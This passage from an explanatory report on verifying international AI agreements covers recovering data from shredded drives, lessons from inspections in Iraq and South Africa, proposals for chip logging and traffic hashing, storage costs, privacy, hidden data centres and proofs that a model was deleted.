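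Seen this way, NSA's size limit looks lenient. NSA applies the same 2 mm limit to every kind of flash device, and a fragment of that size holds far more bits now that chips have more layers. If fragments were as easy to read as whole chips, shredding to 2 mm would offer no protection, because any one piece would be enough to identify a model.

### Why a fragment that holds charge can't be read

The charge in a flash cell doesn't depend on the rest of the chip. If a shredder leaves part of a chip uncrushed, the cells there will probably keep their charge for years, just as they do in an unplugged drive, but reading the data from them is a separate problem.

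In a modern chip, the cells form vertical strings that run through all the layers. To read one page, the chip does the following:

1. It sets the layer that contains the page to a test voltage.
2. It sets all the other layers to a higher voltage, at which their cells conduct whatever they hold.
3. It measures whether current flows through each string. With four bits per cell, it has to do this at several test voltages.

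The circuits that supply these voltages and measure the currents serve a large area of the chip. A fragment has lost its power connections and most of the wiring between its cells and these circuits. The layers are a few tens of nanometers thick, and the break has probably smeared some of them together. To read the fragment electrically, a laboratory would have to connect a probe to each of 280 layers along the broken edge, then to thousands of fine wires across the top.

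The alternative is to look at the charge directly. Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods did this in 2016 with older chips, with features of 0.35 and 0.21 micrometers. They removed material from the back of the chips until only a thin layer of oxide covered the cells, then scanned the cells with an electron microscope. Charged and uncharged cells differed in brightness, so software could read the bits from the images.

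Those chips were intact and had a single layer of cells that each stored one bit. In a 280-layer chip, the laboratory would have to expose the cells layer by layer without disturbing the charge in the layers below, and distinguish 16 levels of charge instead of two. There seems to be no public demonstration of data recovery from any shredded flash chip, and a method for current chips would still have to be invented.

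Fragments of hard disk platters are a little more promising, because the data is magnetized into a single film at the surface, which a magnetic force microscope can image without wiring. At about two million bits per inch, a 2 mm stretch of track holds about 20 KB, or three or four complete sectors. An image 10 micrometers across would cover about 28 KB, more than enough to identify a declared model.

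Each bit is about 13 nanometers long, close to the finest detail these microscopes can show. After imaging the bits, the laboratory would have to undo the drive's recording code, scrambling and error correction, probably with the manufacturer's help. Scratches and heat from the shredder would make all this harder. An inspectorate with a large budget might eventually read a few sectors from an undamaged fragment, but nobody appears to have published such a result for a current drive.

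Rebuilding a model from fragments is not feasible. Imaging one side of a 2 mm fragment would take nine months at ten minutes per picture, and the platters of one 30 TB drive would break into tens of thousands of such fragments.

### Iraq: weapons destroyed without witnesses

Even when drives are beyond recovery, an inspector can ask why the operator destroyed them. Weapons inspectors have faced this problem before, most famously in Iraq.

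In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to have them destroyed under international supervision. Iraq declared only some of them. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest, along with many of the records, without inspectors. It admitted this in March 1992.

The UN inspectors then had to work out whether Iraq had destroyed everything it claimed. They did best with missiles. Iraq had bought 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, so the inspectors had an independent figure to check against. They dug up the remains, compared serial numbers and had engine parts analyzed abroad, which Iraq refused to allow for a time. By 1997 they could account for 817 of the 819.

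UN inspectors had far less success verifying the destruction of Iraq's biological agents. Iraq said that it had made about 8,500 liters of anthrax and poured it away in 1991. In January 2003 Hans Blix, then the head of the UN inspections, told the Security Council that there was no convincing evidence that the anthrax had been destroyed. Inspectors could test the soil where Iraq said it had dumped the anthrax, but the tests could hardly show how much had gone into the ground.

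Drives are like the missiles in that an inspector can count them, match them to the manufacturer's sales records and perhaps confirm from debris that the operator destroyed them. None of this shows what was on the drives or whether another copy exists. The weights are more like the anthrax, because one saved copy is enough to make any number of others, just as a small sample of anthrax is enough to grow more.

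Shredded drives are also harder to count than broken missiles. NSA tells its staff to remove all labels and markings first, destroy devices in bulk and mix the debris. These are sensible precautions against spies, but they break the link between a fragment and a serial number. An inspector can still weigh the debris. An operator that claims to have shredded 3,300 hard drives should have about 2.3 tonnes of it, but the weight would be the same if the operator had shredded old office drives and kept the ones that held the model.

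Iraq also offered the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991, but only in February 2003, almost 12 years later. Blix thought the list would be useful because inspectors could interview the people on it separately and compare their accounts. Destroying thousands of drives also takes a crew, and asking for their names is one of the easiest things an inspector can do.

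After the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. Its head, David Kay, told Congress that October that in many offices, laboratories and companies his teams had found hard drives destroyed, particular files burned and equipment cleaned of all traces of use. At one headquarters in Baghdad, a basement archive had escaped the bombing, but someone had burned individual binders to small piles of ash, and the computers' hard drives had been smashed. Kay reasoned that a looter would have taken the computers to sell. At a prison, one pile of burned documents was still warm in July, months after the main fighting.

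Kay concluded that the destruction was deliberate, and he was probably right. The group found in its final report, which Charles Duelfer delivered in 2004, that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in 2003 and had very probably destroyed its old ones in the early 1990s, as it had claimed, although the group could not document that all the biological agent was gone. Before that report, many people would have taken the destruction to mean that the drives had held evidence of current weapons.

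Nobody knows what was on most of the drives. Kay himself thought that some of the burned binders had held financial and intelligence records. Officials of a collapsing dictatorship had many reasons to burn files, such as to conceal torture, theft or the names of informers. Targeted destruction therefore showed that somebody had something to hide, but not that it was what the inspectors were looking for.

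People also had private reasons to stay silent about what they had destroyed. American investigators later learned that Iraqi biologists had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been too frightened of him to tell the UN. Similarly, an engineer at a company who had shredded the wrong drives, or sold some that were meant for the shredder, might lie to an inspector to keep their job.

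### South Africa: destroyed documents and a uranium balance

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and had started on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the program in 1990. Engineers dismantled the bombs and melted down the uranium. In July 1991 the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans such weapons for nearly all its members. Later that year, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began checking its nuclear material, though they had not yet been officially told what it had been for.

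Meanwhile the government destroyed the program's designs and technical documents, about 12,000 of them by most accounts. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993, after the destruction was finished. He then let the IAEA examine the former program, including its buildings and staff.

South Africa, like Iraq, destroyed weapons and documents without international inspectors. South Africa did so before admitting that either had existed. Yet in September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found nothing to suggest that South Africa's declaration of nuclear material was incomplete or that any part of the weapons program remained.

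The inspectors could reach this conclusion because nearly all the highly enriched uranium in the bombs had come from one pilot plant whose operating records had survived. Burning blueprints also leaves the uranium itself intact. From the records, the inspectors estimated how much uranium had gone into the plant, how much enriched uranium had come out and how much waste it had left. They compared these estimates with the material they could weigh and measure. The two did not match well at first, and resolving the difference took a lot of work, much of it on the waste.

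South Africa also helped the inspectors by inviting them to go anywhere they wanted, within reason. Former staff explained what they had done, and the government let the IAEA watch workers fill in two deep shafts dug in the Kalahari desert for a nuclear test. The government had also appointed an independent auditor, the physicist Wynand Mouton, to oversee the dismantling while it was still secret.

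The case shows that inspectors can sometimes do without destroyed documents, but the approach doesn't transfer easily to models. A uranium balance can reveal that a country has hidden 50 kg of enriched uranium because its declared store is 50 kg short, whereas an operator can hide a copy of a model without creating any shortfall.

Even if every drive is gone, an inspector can check how a cluster's computing time was used. A cluster of 4,096 GPUs running for 90 days provides about 8.8 million GPU-hours. If the operator can account for 6 million, the inspector can ask about the other 2.8 million and use electricity bills to see whether the GPUs were mostly busy or idle. This can suggest that a large training run took place, but it can't identify the model or show that nobody kept a copy.

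South Africa also had a good reason to burn the records, since bomb designs are dangerous in anyone's hands. But if the government had called in the IAEA first, inspectors could have recorded what it burned without copying the designs. An AI company might likewise destroy drives to keep a dangerous model from thieves, or because an agreement required it to delete the model. An operator that wants credit for destroying a model should let an inspector record the drives' serial numbers before it shreds them.

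### Ordinary reasons for destroying drives

Data centers routinely destroy drives. The NIST draft notes that destruction may be the only option for a failed drive, because it no longer responds to erase commands. Some customers' contracts require destruction. Large cloud companies crush or shred old drives on site so that no customer's data leaves the building. Many other companies destroy working drives because an accidental leak of personal data would cost far more than the drives are worth.

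An inspector therefore needs to know the normal rate of drive failure. If 1% of 3,300 drives fail in a year, the operator will replace about 33, or slightly more than one every two weeks. If twenty were destroyed in the two weeks before an inspection, chance failures would almost certainly not explain it. A faulty batch or the end of a five-year replacement cycle could, but these leave evidence that is hard to fake afterwards, such as error logs from before the inspection was announced, orders for replacements and complaints to the manufacturer.

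Which drives were destroyed is more informative than how many. Replacement by age removes whole racks that were bought together. Failures are scattered, though a bad batch or an overheated rack can cluster them. An operator would find it much harder to explain, as routine disposal, destroying exactly the storage servers that one project had used, or shredding six-month-old drives that could have been wiped and reused. Kay made this kind of argument about the computers in Baghdad.

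Destroying an unusual number of drives shortly before an inspection is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that an operator trained a forbidden model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of inspected operators had trained one, that 60% of those destroyed unusually many drives, and that 5% of the innocent operators did too. About 39% of the operators that destroyed unusually many drives would then be guilty. That is nearly eight times the initial 5% and would justify a much closer look, but most of these operators would still be innocent.

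US federal courts have faced the same problem with deleted emails and lost phones. Under a rule in force since 2015, a judge may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. Intent is hard for an inspector to prove too, but destroying drives after receiving notice of an inspection comes close to proof, especially if the operator had been told to leave them alone.

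## What proposed AI agreements would have operators keep

US judges can hold deleted evidence against a company that had a duty to preserve it. Researchers who design checks on AI training propose creating a similar duty in advance. The operator would keep records of what its chips did, and the inspector would receive only a hash of each record. The inspector would have little need to search drives for deleted files, because the operator would have to produce the record that matches each hash.

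### Snapshots at random times

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed adding a logging function to the firmware of AI chips. It would work like this:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of that snapshot. It either saves the hash on the chip, where only the firmware can write, or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
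3. The inspector picks chips at random, checks them for tampering and reads the hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to account for the snapshot with a training transcript, which consists of the run's settings, its training data in order and the checkpoints saved along the way.
5. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats a few short stretches of the training, each from one saved checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the saved ones.

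In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance of logging at least one in a month. A snapshot from one chip is enough to expose a run. For an operator with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a limit of about 10^25 operations per run, inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run twice the limit.

The snapshots take up little space. A 90-day run on 4,096 GPUs would log about 37,000 of them. If each held about 500 MB, an equal share of the 16-bit weights of a model the size of Mistral Large 4, they would total 19 TB and fit on one hard drive. The transcripts are much larger because they contain full checkpoints.

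Nobody can recover weights from a hash, so if the operator has deleted the snapshot and the transcript, inspectors can learn from the hash only that the chip was running with something in its memory. The design needs a rule for missing files, and Shavit borrows one from financial audits, where refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. An operator that wiped its drives before an inspection would destroy the only evidence that could clear it.

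The duty covers small experiments as well as large runs, because an inspector can't tell how big a run was from one chip's share of the weights. Researchers start many small runs and delete most of the results, so having to keep those results could bother them more than the cost of storage.

An operator that lost its files through a fault would be in the same position as one that refused to hand them over. Data recovery could help the honest operator. If a laboratory restores the deleted snapshot, the hash proves that it is the right file, but only if every bit is correct. If the firmware also logged a hash for each 4 KB block, surviving fragments could be verified individually. For a 500 MB snapshot, those hashes would take up about 4 MB.

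A complete transcript isn't conclusive either, because other researchers have forged transcripts that passed earlier versions of this test. Shavit leaves the design of a secure test as an open problem.

### Hashes of a data center's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices on a data center's external connections to hash everything that enters or leaves. Only the hashes go to the inspector, while the operator stores the traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires. The inspector can later pick any hash and ask for the corresponding data, and a secure facility then checks that data by repeating the computation. A 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had already proposed "digital perimeters" that commit to a cluster's traffic in this way.

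If the links inside the data center are encrypted, the operator must also store the keys for each session. Erasing those keys would have the same effect as deleting the records.

A checkpoint saved to storage inside the data center never crosses the outside links, so an operator could train, save and delete a model without producing a hash of it. The design is meant to stop the operator from getting the results out. Sending the weights over a monitored link would leave hashes that the operator has to explain, but hiding the weights in a chatbot's answers is harder to stop. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a 1 TB model this way in under three days.

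Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* builds these devices into a larger system. This working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, distinguishes two kinds of failure. An operator who can't produce the requested data, or whose data doesn't match its hash, fails the test outright. If the data matches but repeating the computation gives a different result, the discrepancy is investigated, because the cause may be technical.

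The operator may delete traffic that it can reproduce exactly. But reproducing or checking a chatbot's answer requires the model that wrote it, so the operator would have to keep the weights of every model it had served for as long as the inspector could ask about that model's answers. Storing them would cost almost nothing, since a model the size of Mistral Large 4 takes up 2.1 TB.

One of the paper's example rules would have operators submit a hash of every training checkpoint to an independent body, without revealing the checkpoint itself. An inspector could use a dated list of thousands of such hashes to detect a training run even after the operator had deleted everything, and to identify a recovered checkpoint exactly if the file was complete.

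### Accounting for chip-hours

Other proposals require the operator to explain how it used its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that data centers keep a registry of chip activity. The inspector would confirm parts of the registry by re-running some of the declared jobs. The operator would then have to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

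Under this rule, if an operator deletes a job's records, the job's hours count as unexplained. Losing the records of a few small jobs would do no harm, but losing a third of the records would look the same as hiding a large run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation without the others:

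- security features built into AI chips
- network taps between chips
- sensors that measure, for instance, power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

None of the six methods involves searching storage drives, though the first three rely on comparing the measurements with data and code the operator has declared. Staff and intelligence agencies can still provide evidence after the operator has deleted everything.

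Baker and colleagues also address operators that won't cooperate. An agreement could presume that they had broken the main rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also make the refusal itself a violation. The second measure seems better suited to lost records, because the inspector would not have to accuse an operator with a broken storage system of training a forbidden model. Iraq could have been penalized in 1992 for destroying weapons without inspectors present, whether or not it had any left.

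### What forensic researchers want preserved

Researchers in AI forensics, the investigation of AI systems after an accident or crime, have listed evidence to keep, though not with treaties in mind. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, recommend that whoever holds a model should hash and sign its weights and training data, save checkpoints, and record which model it was derived from.

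They also rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly each disappears, with GPU memory first and weights and checkpoints second to last. This ranking suits a released model with copies on many servers, but not training checkpoints, which operators often delete within hours, or an operator that is deliberately destroying evidence.

They warn that a company may update or retire a model before an investigation starts, leaving nobody outside the company able to examine the version that caused the harm. They call for a dated, verifiable record that ties each observed behavior to an exact model version. They add that companies have no standard procedure for handing over such evidence.

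The EU's AI Act, which is already law, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to keep technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. The articles that set these requirements don't mention weights. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

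Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, list the traces that each stage of an AI system's life may leave, including backups and version histories. For training, they list checkpoints, the final model, the model it was adapted from and records of its error rate during training. If the hardware was rented, they also list contracts, payments and usage logs, and an operator can't delete the hardware owner's invoices by wiping its own drives.

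### The cost of keeping everything

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a year of traffic from a data center with 100,000 GPUs. They assume each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and each token leaves in its own 200-byte message. The operator would have to store about 1,260 PB and the inspector about 200 PB of hashes. At €500 for a 28 TB hard drive, the operator's drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is under 1% of the cost of such a data center.

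They call this a pessimistic upper limit, which is accurate for the volume of data. Hashing messages in groups of 100 would cut the hashes to 2 PB. Storing only the tokens, at 4 bytes each, would cut the operator's share to about 25 PB if software could rebuild the messages around them.

The price leaves out servers, electricity and spare copies. At a 1% failure rate, 450 of the 45,000 drives would fail each year, and an honest operator with a single copy could not answer about 1% of the inspector's questions. Erasure coding with two extra pieces for every eight pieces of data would let the operator answer nearly all of those questions and raise the cost of the drives to about €28 million.

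Training transcripts involve a different trade-off, between storage and the work of checking them. The table applies the same drive price to a 90-day run on 4,096 GPUs with 12.6 TB checkpoints. The last column assumes the inspector's trusted cluster has 256 GPUs as efficient as the operator's.

| Operator keeps a checkpoint every | Number kept | Storage | Cost of drives | Time to repeat one stretch |
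|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4,320 | 54 PB | €970,000 | 8 hours |
| 6 hours | 360 | 4.5 PB | €81,000 | 4 days |
| 24 hours | 90 | 1.1 PB | €20,000 | 16 days |

Long stretches of training between checkpoints are also harder to verify, because tiny hardware differences make two runs of the same training drift apart and the inspector has to tolerate a larger mismatch. An operator could keep a checkpoint every 30 minutes for a million euros, which is small next to the price of 4,096 GPUs, but Shavit expects operators to resist even moderate overheads.

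An agreement would also have to set how long operators keep the records. Shavit gives the example of checking for runs that ended within the past month. Cankaya prefers longer storage, because an inspector could later search old records with better software, and a cheater would have to guess what that software might find. By comparison, a 2021 US government memorandum required civilian agencies with the most demanding level of logging to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. The government replaced that memorandum in May 2026.

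### Secrets on the drives

The stored records would contain customers' private conversations, and a duty to keep them can conflict with promises to users, as a dispute in the newspapers' case against OpenAI shows. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, and the duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

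A hash can reveal the data it covers if that data is short enough to guess. If each hash covered a message with a single token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month, so they recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together. Weights don't have this problem, because nobody can guess 500 MB of them.

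Imaging a drive reveals far more than a hash does. One storage server on a shared cluster may hold pieces of unreleased models, training data, source code and the work of unrelated customers. A state that feared espionage would be very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors take copies away. Shavit's design lets the operator remove storage drives from its servers before sending the servers to an inspection site.

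Cankaya's system forbids confidential data from leaving the building, even in encrypted form, so an inspector could not take encrypted drives away in the hope of finding a key later. The inspector could still seal the drives on the premises, but the operator would remain close to them for years.

Cankaya proposes checking operators' records in an isolated room inside the operator's facility. At least three small clusters process the same data there, including one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if all the clusters produce the same one, and it contains as little information as possible, for instance which hashes had a problem.

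The same room could probably be used to search for deleted data. The inspector's carving software would read the drives there, compare the fragments with a declared model and release only a yes or no. This looks feasible for a known model, but a secret model would be harder to identify because an examiner has to look at the fragments and decide what to try next. The loss of the newspapers' search results suggests that the operator should not control the room's computers.

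### Sites that keep nothing

These duties apply only to the operators and chips that an inspector knows about. Cankaya and colleagues do not cover hidden data centers, and many chips sold before an agreement would lack the hardware that Shavit's logging needs.

Shavit proposes that governments track each chip from the factory to its owner, and investigate if an owner reports that many were lost or destroyed. Checking whether the report was true would raise the same problems as counting shredded drives. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centers, partly because a training run can be spread over many small sites.

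Baker and colleagues suggest that staff could report hidden sites. To protect staff who do, an agreement could require relevant employees to make periodic visits of equal length to an office run by the inspector, so that the operator can't tell who reported something.

If an inspector finds a hidden site, there will be no hashes or transcripts, and recovering deleted data may be the only way to learn what happened there. The lowest level of recovery may be enough. If the agreement requires operators to declare every large cluster, running a hidden one is already a violation, and fragments of optimizer state would show that it was probably used for training. The inspector would need to identify the model only if they wanted to know how dangerous it was or where else it had gone.

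### Proving that a model is gone

An agreement or a court may instead require an operator to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered this several times. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained face recognition on customers' pictures without proper consent. The settlement gave the company 90 days to delete the models and algorithms built from those pictures and to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC imposed similar orders on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

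The proof of deletion in these cases is essentially a person's word, backed by the threat of prosecution. That may work reasonably well with a company whose employees could testify against it. It would be much weaker between rival states, where an official who signs a false statement is following government policy.

In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a proof of secure erasure, which lets an inspector confirm that a small device such as a sensor has erased its memory without taking anyone's word for it. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, and the device returns a short code calculated from all of it. The key for this calculation is the last part of the data, so the device must store everything before it can start. If the memory has no room for anything else, the old contents must be gone.

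Cankaya proposes a similar test for AI servers. The inspector fills the memory and drives with random data and then asks for pieces of it from unpredictable locations. An operator who tried to keep the 610 GB version of Mistral Large 4 on a 15.36 TB drive would have to discard 4% of the random data, and 200 requests would all miss the discarded part only about once in 3,300 tries. Cankaya expects the test to take tens of minutes for the memory of a group of servers and hours for their local flash drives. Hard drives would take as long as any full overwrite.

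The server must not be able to fetch the answers from another machine. For memory, the inspector can time the replies, since reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and reading a neighboring machine's memory takes one or two microseconds. Flash drives are slower and their speed varies more, so disconnecting the server from the network is safer.

Spare flash remains a gap, which Cankaya lists as an open question. A 15.36 TB drive may have about 1.1 TB of it, more than enough to hold the 610 GB model. Hiding data there would take modified firmware, but a state could probably manage that. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun early-stage experiments on wiping memory for AI verification.

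Even a perfect proof covers only the device that was tested. Like erasing an encryption key, it can't show that nobody made a copy earlier.

Deletion can also conflict with the duty to keep records. An operator that deletes a model's weights can no longer reproduce the model's answers or match the snapshots on its chips. An agreement that required both deletion and record-keeping would have to let inspectors finish checking a model's history before the operator destroyed the weights.
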